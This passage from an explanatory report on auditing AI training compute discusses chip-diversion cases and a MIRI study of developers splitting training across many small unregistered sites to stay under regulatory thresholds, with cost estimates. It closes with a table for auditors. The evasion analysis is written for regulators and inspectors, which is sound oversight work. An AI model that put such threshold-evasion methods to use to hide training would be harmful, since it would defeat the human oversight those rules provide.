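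The main suspect in this case, Megaspeed, is a provider. The case also shows how much a provider can lose, because Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list by June 2025. The evidence that the US government describes came largely from outside the provider's logs. Officials noticed suspicious activity in 2024, asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, visited Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive.

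The US government has also alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, NDTV Profit reports. Lau and colleagues write that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. These checks would help to find chips that somebody had moved, but they would not reveal that a customer was using a chip remotely, because the chip stays in its rack.

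These cases are about where chips went and who used them, and none proves that a developer understated its training compute. The authorities mostly accept declared figures without checking them, so a lack of proven cases would be weak evidence that developers are honest.

### Training that no provider's log would show

A developer could avoid cloud providers altogether. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied a developer that buys its own chips and spreads them over many small sites connected by ordinary internet lines. Each site has no more computing power than 16 H100s, the level above which MIRI's proposed treaty would require registration. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then combine their results.

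Rahman used a simulator to estimate the cheapest hardware for several targets, with up to two years for training:

| Target (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Compute for an equally good model in one data centre (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 x 10^24 |
| 3.8 x 10^25, as for Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 x 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 x 10^25 |

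The targets exclude work that the sites waste because their copies of the model drift apart. At the $31 million level, only 37% of the work is useful, so the chips would perform about 2.7 x 10^25 operations in total. The legal threshold counts all operations, including wasted ones, so this developer would pass it after about nine months of the two-year run. The last column also accounts for the small memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model on more text than is efficient.

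Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would cost the developer about 120 times as much, for a model equivalent to one trained with only about three times as much compute. This kind of evasion is therefore a realistic threat to the European threshold but much less of a threat to California's.

The costs cover only hardware, not electricity or staff. They also assume that a run can last up to two years, a limit Rahman chose for a world in which a treaty has slowed AI progress. Under current conditions, Rahman calculates, a run longer than about four and a half months makes little sense, because a later run with better hardware and methods would overtake it. Finishing within four and a half months would take more than five times as many chips, or over $150 million of hardware for the 10^25 target. The estimates for the largest runs are especially uncertain, because Rahman fitted the simulator to experiments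 with no more than 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters.

Splitting the chips between sites makes sense only if larger clusters have to register or attract inspectors. Otherwise the developer could put them all in one building for about a third of the cost. In both arrangements, even a perfect audit of every cloud company would miss the run because it would not appear in any provider's records.

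Rahman considers internet monitoring nearly useless here and recommends chip registries, short-notice inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. The more sites a developer uses, the more technicians know about them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalty, and Rahman proposes a similar programme for unauthorised training. Such rewards should work well against companies but poorly against states. Rahman also recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed, which would make the 10^25 run about 50% more expensive and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. MIRI has added this memory limit to its proposed treaty, according to its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

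### Which records help against which evader

| Suspected evader | Most useful evidence | Evidence to distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of a neutral provider | The provider's bill, rack power, traffic at the switches | The customer's job entries and telemetry |
| Customer using several accounts or providers | Ownership checks, payments, bills from every provider, traffic between jobs | Any one provider's records on their own |
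| Provider hiding its own run | Suppliers' invoices, the electricity company's meter, customers' copies of bills | The provider's job entries, inventory and summaries |
| Integrated developer | Suppliers' invoices, the electricity company's meter, inspections, employees, re-running part of the training | Internal bills and job entries |
| Provider and customer acting together | The electricity company's meter, the auditor's own sensors, employees of both | A match between the bill and the job entries |
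| Owner of small unregistered sites | Chip sales, payments, whistleblowers, inspections | The absence of a record at any cloud provider |

An auditor of the invented run should therefore ask who owns the customer, and whether the provider has a stake in it, before opening any logs. If the two companies are independent, the bill for 16,320 accelerators is good evidence that the customer rented that many, and the auditor can concentrate on utilisation and on other accounts with the same owner. If the provider owns a fifth of the customer, the auditor should first compare the bill with the electricity company's readings and the chip supplier's invoices.
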